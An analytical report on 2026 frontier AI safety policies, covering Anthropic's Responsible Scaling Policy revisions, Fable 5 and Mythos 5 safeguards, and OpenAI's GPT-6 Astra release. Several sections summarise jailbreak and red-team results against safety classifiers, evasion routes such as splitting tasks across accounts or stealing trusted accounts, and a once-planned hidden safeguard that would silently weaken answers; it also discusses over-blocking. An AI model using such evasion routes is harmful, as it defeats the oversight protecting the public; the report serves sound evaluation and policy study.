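The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed particular safeguards. The second, in October 2024, replaced the ASL-3 list with required outcomes and criteria for showing that they had been met. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, stopped defining standards for future levels because Anthropic had found lists of controls too rigid for models that did not yet exist. Instead, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

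The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has two thresholds for weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 replaced CBRN-3 and covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic may no longer expect these weapons to lead to catastrophe, but note that the company gave no explanation.

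Anthropic's plan nearly matches its own recommendation at CB-1 but diverges from it at CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects, but does not guarantee, will satisfy the recommendation. For CB-2, it recommends that developers withstand even well-funded, well-staffed attackers. That would probably require security close to SL4, a level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more subjects and to advise governments on detecting the worst threats early. It doesn't say that it expects this to meet the recommendation.

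Anthropic rewrote CB-2 itself in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic, version 3.3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| Typical attacker | A moderately resourced team backed by experts | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Damage | "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
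| Point of comparison | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording requires the model to provide more help, but it covers less harmful weapons. Suppose a model lets a team that already includes a world-leading specialist finish in six months instead of two years. That is plausibly significant help, so it could have counted in February. Since May it counts only if the model could substitute for the specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. A weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 now qualifies, whereas before May it had to be far worse.

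Anthropic said the change was meant to follow the threat more closely. "Substitute" is at least easier to test than "significantly help", because researchers can compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist. But it gives a later warning, because a model will probably make experts much faster before it can replace them. Version 3.4, from July, kept the new wording, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

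### Risk Reports

The third new element is a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each threat, Anthropic must set out the evidence about the models, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the remaining risk. It must then explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The format resembles the risk reports that Greenblatt proposed as an alternative to safety cases. Anthropic calls its May 2025 safeguards report a "proto-Risk Report".

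Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and from novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic based the rating for known weapons on its ASL-3 safeguards. It based the higher rating, for novel weapons, on its judgment that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help create them. The only current protection against novel weapons listed in the report's summary was continued monitoring of what Anthropic's models could do.

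Anthropic rates its own risks, and its policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the separate threshold for automating AI research and the public report also omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research anyway. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points out that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

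The first condition has become harder to interpret. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the rule on outside review refers to models that cross the threshold, so it is unclear whether the next report needs outside review.

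### One developer and the whole industry

Critics object most to Anthropic's removal of a sentence from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2, which was in force when it released Opus 4, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". That implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. Version 3.0 contains no such general commitment.

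thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's detailed reading of the new text, argues that almost nothing in it can now stop a release. A Risk Report can conclude that the danger is high without blocking anything. The developer must make a strong argument, but Anthropic judges its own: "They decide what is a good argument." The old levels were useful to outsiders because they tied the company's hands, or at least forced it to admit when it had broken its word.

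Anthropic replies that one company cannot make the industry safe. If it paused while less careful rivals continued, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. It adds that a company may be unable to reach some of the higher standards alone. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund report the further argument that a company has a reason to deny crossing a threshold if crossing it triggers very costly measures.

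This defence works better for security than for misuse safeguards. A private company may well need a government's help to keep out a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't need help to run a better classifier, and Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. A version of the argument does apply to misuse, because blocking an attacker achieves little if a rival offers an equally capable model without protection. But where Anthropic's model is clearly the most capable, its safeguards determine how much help the attacker gets.

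The policy partly accounts for this. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make the strong argument. If all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match them. As thezvi observes, neither case covers the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards.

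Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but became more favourable. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same thresholds without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

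*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause shows that a company can hold models back without a rule that compels it, and version 3.1 had stated explicitly that Anthropic remained free to do so. But because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can also end it without showing outsiders that the safeguards have caught up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief executive and published the same month, called for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits across the industry.

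## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model under two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software could use it, through Project Glasswing. On 9 June the company released a somewhat stronger successor to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of this model with the same weights. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has extra classifiers. Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, has some of those safeguards lifted.

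One test shows how much ability the safeguards must restrain. Anthropic gave several models known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked for working exploits. Mythos 5 produced one in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable public model, did so in 8.8%. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers for cyber risk because the model could not run large operations without people, but chose to add the new safeguards anyway.

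Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes a plan to lift safeguards one subject at a time. Glasswing partners would get the model without its cyber safeguards. A small number of biologists would later get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber safeguards still on.

### What happens to a flagged request

A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If a Fable 5 user asks for help breaking into a company's server and the probe flags the request as suspicious, the conversation goes to a separate classifier model. The two results together determine whether the request is blocked. The design follows the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it expects widespread abuse to depend on them.

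Besides exploits, the cyber classifiers cover other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving between machines inside a network, and work that could serve either attack or defence. The biology and chemistry classifiers were broader still at launch and caught most requests on those subjects. They supplemented the older ASL-3 classifiers, which block a narrow set of weapons requests.

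In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests in Fable's place, and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. Software that calls Fable through the API instead receives a refusal by default, with a category for the reason. The developer can then resend the request to another model or turn on automatic fallback. Anthropic's guide *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* warns developers to plan for these refusals and for new billing rules.

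The cyber classifiers rarely missed attempts that made no effort to evade them. In a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 such attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so a fair amount of work had often been done by then.

Anthropic originally planned to hide Fable 5's safeguards against helping rivals build frontier language models. The original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The model would have become less effective in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. Two days after the release, Anthropic replaced it with the visible fallback used by the model's other safeguards. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker less to learn from, but honest users can't tell a deliberate limit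 from an ordinary bad answer.

### Why fall back instead of refusing

If a classifier flags a biology student's question by mistake, the student still gets an answer from a model that was Anthropic's best public one until Fable's release, rather than a refusal. Because these mistakes do less harm, Anthropic could make its classifiers much broader than it would have risked with refusals.

The fallback limits the danger to what Opus 4.8 can do, but does not eliminate it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is roughly right for the hardest ones, as the Firefox results show, but an automated attacker got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards on, to complete 57% of a set of short and mostly simple cyber tasks. Anthropic itself claims only that Fable 5 gives cyberattackers no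 uplift relative to Opus 4.8.

This reasoning works only while the substitute is clearly weaker, and by September it no longer was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cyber evaluation in the document. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable, and cyber safeguards that it considered about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Without these safeguards, redirecting Fable's most dangerous requests to Opus would have provided very little protection.

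Fallbacks also make over-blocking harder to see. In Anthropic's standard test of harmless but sensitive requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the programming interface, with the classifiers and model switching active. A request that Opus answers presumably doesn't count as refused, even if the user needed Fable. More usefully, the launch post reports that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Sessions contain many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers flagged, but Fable's users evidently encountered the safeguards far more often.

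### Attacks on the cyber safeguards

Anthropic and outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards before release. For most of the tests, Anthropic wrote realistic tasks, including exploiting vulnerabilities and making ransomware. It chose ones that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure probably meant that the safeguards had worked, not that the model was incapable. Much of the testing used Opus 4.8, with very similar safeguards, rather than Fable itself.

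| Tester | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5, final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later, sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
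| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack; about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
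| ALICE | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

The automated attacker gives the clearest comparison, because Anthropic ran it against several models. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The bounty hunters' thousand hours of work is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they could not rewind or restart after a block, as the automated attacker could. Anthropic concedes that they also lacked API access, so they could not automate their attacks heavily.

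On single questions, the unnamed partner got no harmful answers with 30 public jailbreaks, while the Institute's team had a working jailbreak within hours. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's defences were good against known techniques and weaker against people who could invent new ones. The Institute warned that its findings were interim. It had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, so it advised against comparing Fable with other models by how long its team took.

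Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is closer to a testable requirement than the ASL-3 standard's "significant obstacles", because it names an attacker and a rough amount of time, but it doesn't define failure. The Institute's testers got a question answered on the first day but had not reliably completed a whole attack when the Institute reported, so whether the safeguards fell short depends on which of these counts as failure.

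Several days is also a short time for a criminal group that expects to make millions from a single exploit. Anthropic answers that jailbreaks should be slow and costly enough for it to notice them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

All of these robustness tests concern cybersecurity. For biology, the system card reports in detail what the model can do but gives no comparable figures for how well the new classifiers resist attack.

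### The bypass that took Fable offline

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

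Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Comparing the model with less capable ones is the right way to judge uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

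The episode also shows why the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of a safeguard. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A jailbreak may therefore give access only to material in the margin. Anthropic says this was true of every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June.

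With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has started to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

The Amazon bypass would score low on the first point of such a scale. Governments had no agreed scale in June, which led to a shutdown of nearly three weeks over work that a much weaker model could do.

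Although Anthropic considered the problem minor, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The cost to biologists and security researchers

Security professionals outside Glasswing lost the part of the model most useful to them. They have to find vulnerabilities before they can repair them, but Fable 5's safeguards treated the search as potentially hostile, and Anthropic advised them to use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program. The gap between 88.4% and 8.8% in the Firefox test therefore affected many defenders as well as attackers.

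Anthropic later reversed part of this. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Fable 5.1's classifiers also raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

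Medical researchers complained early. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who mocked a model that would respond to a question about Alzheimer's disease by "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". The complaint was partly about the safeguards on AI development, which could affect medical researchers who build their own models.

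Anthropic had expected the biology classifiers to frustrate people. It says that a narrower version would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that it preferred to give everyone else the model first. On 7 August, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, it replaced the classifiers with ones trained on a rewritten set of rules. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifiers cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about health, lab results and schoolwork. If they miss nothing important, the fallbacks they eliminated were unnecessary.

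Professional biologists gained much less, because Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research or drug development. Those researchers now have to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted users looser biology safeguards.

### A close call on novel weapons

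Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic was not fully confident that the model met CB-1, but it wanted compelling evidence before concluding that the model was below that threshold, and it had none. The model gave specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time, and it scored 0.56 on a test of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221.

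It called its judgment on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that the model might qualify came from an exercise on rice disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three beat all of them in both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

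Anthropic read this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. Every team used the model, so the exercise also can't show whether the specialists would have beaten the non-specialists without it. The result is good evidence that specialists using Mythos 5 had no large advantage on this task, and weaker evidence that the model was the reason.

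Experts who probed Mythos 5 for help with weapons also called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. It was the best of the models tested at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly, and the only one that still performed well when Anthropic supplied misleading training data.

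In Anthropic's view, two weaknesses kept the model below the threshold. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced one that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment and carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it did not know which would have worked.

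The answer also depended on the fact that Anthropic rewrote CB-2 two weeks before the release. The system card states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This wording is very close to "significantly help" in the earlier version of CB-2, so the model might have crossed the old threshold, although that version also required far deadlier weapons.

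Anthropic protected against both threats anyway. The ASL-3 classifiers cover known weapons, and Fable 5 has broad biology classifiers mainly because the company thought Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. These protections are close to what Anthropic had planned in its policy for a model that *had* crossed CB-2, so the formal verdict matters less for Fable's users than for the risk of theft. Anthropic conceded that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

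### The same judgment for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept Fable 5's biology safeguards on Fable 5.1. Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but thought the evidence was thin. The verdict depended heavily on the opinions of a small group of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had received 2 to 10 times the resources the model had, which could make the model look weaker than it was.

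They objected most to the lack of outside review. Anthropic had given a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to third parties to assess other dangers, but had disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Because the verdict rested on subjective evidence, much of it unpublished, they wanted an independent assessor to see all the evidence and publish a conclusion.

On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair, which again share a single model. Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded. The company again judged the model below CB-2.

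The new evidence partly answered the complaint about numbers, because each of two expert exercises had 16 participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. In the exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the best report, the reverse of what happened in the rice exercise. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising which ideas were new.

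Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees with the verdict but objects to the method, in which each model scores slightly higher than the last and Anthropic then decides whether the total is enough. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that keep these models below CB-2, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also asks what result would have crossed the threshold, since Mythos 5 passed several benchmarks that Anthropic calls notable, including one set at the 75th percentile of skilled human participants, without crossing it.

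## GPT-6 Astra, a release rated Critical for cyberattack

On 3 September 2026, three months after Anthropic released Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that could break into well-defended software by itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own policy. The policy allows such a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself judged that they did.

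### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

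| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help |
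| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | The same |
| During development | Security controls; for cyber, also safeguards against the model's own actions before large-scale internal use | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk; until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, "halt further development" |

OpenAI can keep a model rated High on its own computers, under good security, while it finishes the misuse safeguards. It can't do that with a model rated Critical, because a thief or a malicious employee could do severe damage with it before release.

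The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework gives examples of safeguards and evidence only for High models. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Two reports and one decision

For each model the framework covers, OpenAI compiles a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report. It can decide whether the model has reached High or Critical, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

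A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable limits to this information. The group considers the report alongside the risk that other companies' models already create. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

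The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. That person also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework gives nobody outside the company a vote.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm the rival's release and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

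### What can count as evidence

To show that safeguards against malicious users are sufficient, OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims:

- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help. OpenAI could support this with red-teamers' success for a given amount of effort, the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases, and the results of bounties and benchmarks.
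- **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI catches misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable. Possible evidence includes the accuracy of each monitor under attack, how fast reviewers respond, how long repairs take, and how easily red-teamers can open new accounts undetected.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get the dangerous ability won't misuse it. The suggested evidence is a gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse.

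OpenAI describes these as illustrations, not a checklist. But in the framework it also tells its staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and to choose "an efficacy threshold", in effect a pass mark.

### Sixteen days from warning to release

The events began with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to isolate its test environments and add monitoring.

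On 18 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Internally, it encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them and monitored all work in which Astra used tools. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

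OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the evidence. In the most direct tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and source code but no hints. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and build a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

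Outside results were less clear-cut. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued for a High rating, but it chose the more cautious reading.

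It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. It stopped some work and imposed new controls on the rest. But the system card describes measures for Astra rather than a general standard, and the rewrite was still in progress two weeks before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argued that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made these emergency safeguards permanent.

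### The safeguards against malicious users

OpenAI planned for three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems costing billions of dollars. Its threat model includes both small groups and well-funded ones, and attackers who split a job into harmless-looking steps across several accounts.

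**Model training.** OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. It also trained a stricter setting into Astra, in which the model refuses most cyber requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI applies this setting to accounts that seem to pose a higher risk.

A fast classifier screens every conversation for cyber or biological content and sends anything it flags to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, detectors also monitor Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check runs. For ordinary users, the system blocks some work that Astra itself might not refuse, such as large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities.

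**Account enforcement.** Repeated suspicious requests can lead to a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then restrict the account, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the user. Companies that build products on Astra can label each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one without cutting off the others.

Security professionals can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak. Its Daybreak Blue tier loosens restrictions for authorised defensive work, but keeps monitoring and still blocks help with the most dangerous tasks. OpenAI began with a small group of testers. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals verify their identity, and each member must turn on stronger account security.

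With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% without it. On simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission to test their own defences, it completed 76.9% with Daybreak Blue and 7.4% without. The low figures show that the default safeguards stop nearly all such requests when nobody tries to evade them, including legitimate ones from ordinary users. A stolen Daybreak account could therefore be more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks, so OpenAI's case depends heavily on how well it vets people and protects their accounts.

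### What the tests found

OpenAI first tested the model alone, with the monitors off, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other AI models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because the attacker models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra also failed to refuse the other 8.5%, so an attacker who can keep trying different prompts still has plenty of opportunity to succeed.

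A second test used attackers that could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. It did better than earlier models. OpenAI took this as promising evidence that the training had generalised, because these attackers were quite different from those used in training.

OpenAI also scored Astra's handling of cyber requests from 0 (clearly forbidden) to 1 (safe). On chats drawn from real use, Astra scored 0.970, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. On simulated agent tasks based on real ones, it scored 0.997, up from 0.985. Astra therefore improved mainly at resisting jailbreaks and in long tasks, not in ordinary conversation.

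The most relevant tests were attacks on the whole system. OpenAI retried old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and none produced a successful exploit. Automated searches for new methods, however, found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. One measured part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip just to run the model under attack. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which real attackers can't.

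Four private red-teaming companies then attacked the system, with feedback on which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that OpenAI counted as serious, meaning one that opened up enough forbidden help without making the model much less capable. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's own searches had found new jailbreaks, so the outside teams may have had too little time or information. The card doesn't give the companies' names or the hours they spent. It also reports no attempt by the UK AI Security Institute to break Astra's misuse safeguards, although the Institute tested other aspects of the model.

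The table compares these results with the evidence that OpenAI's framework suggests.

| Suggested evidence | Reported for Astra | Gap in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming success for a given effort | New jailbreaks from automated searches; no serious ones from four companies | Number of jailbreaks, cost of finding each, and the companies' hours |
| Jailbreaks found in earlier releases | Old cyber jailbreaks retested, with no successful exploit | How common they were |
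| Bounties and benchmarks | 91.5% of fixed cyber prompts refused; improvement against adaptive attackers | No bounty result |
| Accuracy of each monitor under attack | Combined monitoring system tested on difficult cases chosen or checked by experts | No separate attack results for each monitor |
| Speed of human review | A description of when cases go to review | No deadlines or past performance |
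| Time to repair a jailbreak | A rapid-response team | No repair times |
| Success at opening new accounts undetected | Identity checks for trusted users; bans | No test |
| Gradual release, with monitoring for abuse | Small group of testers first, then wider access | No figures on abuse or rejected applicants |

Robustness has the most published evidence and trust-based access has the least, even though trusted users get far more of Astra's dangerous ability. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report contains further details that the company considers unsuitable for publication, partly because they could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold a classifier's rules, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of hours a red team worked.

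### Biology: High but not Critical

OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, including a virology test on which it scored 55.8% against a threshold of 31%. To be cautious, OpenAI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a correct answer. Astra exceeded one of the three thresholds only under this method, which raised its score from 63.3% to 90%.

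Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests of biological design, three of which are new. It came closest on a test of predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary, and based the thresholds for the other three tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer. It trained Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to miss the same requests. In a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 98.2% of those on the most severe biology subjects, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set of biology requests, its safety score for the most severe ones rose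 from 0.943 to 0.998, while its refusal rate for harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

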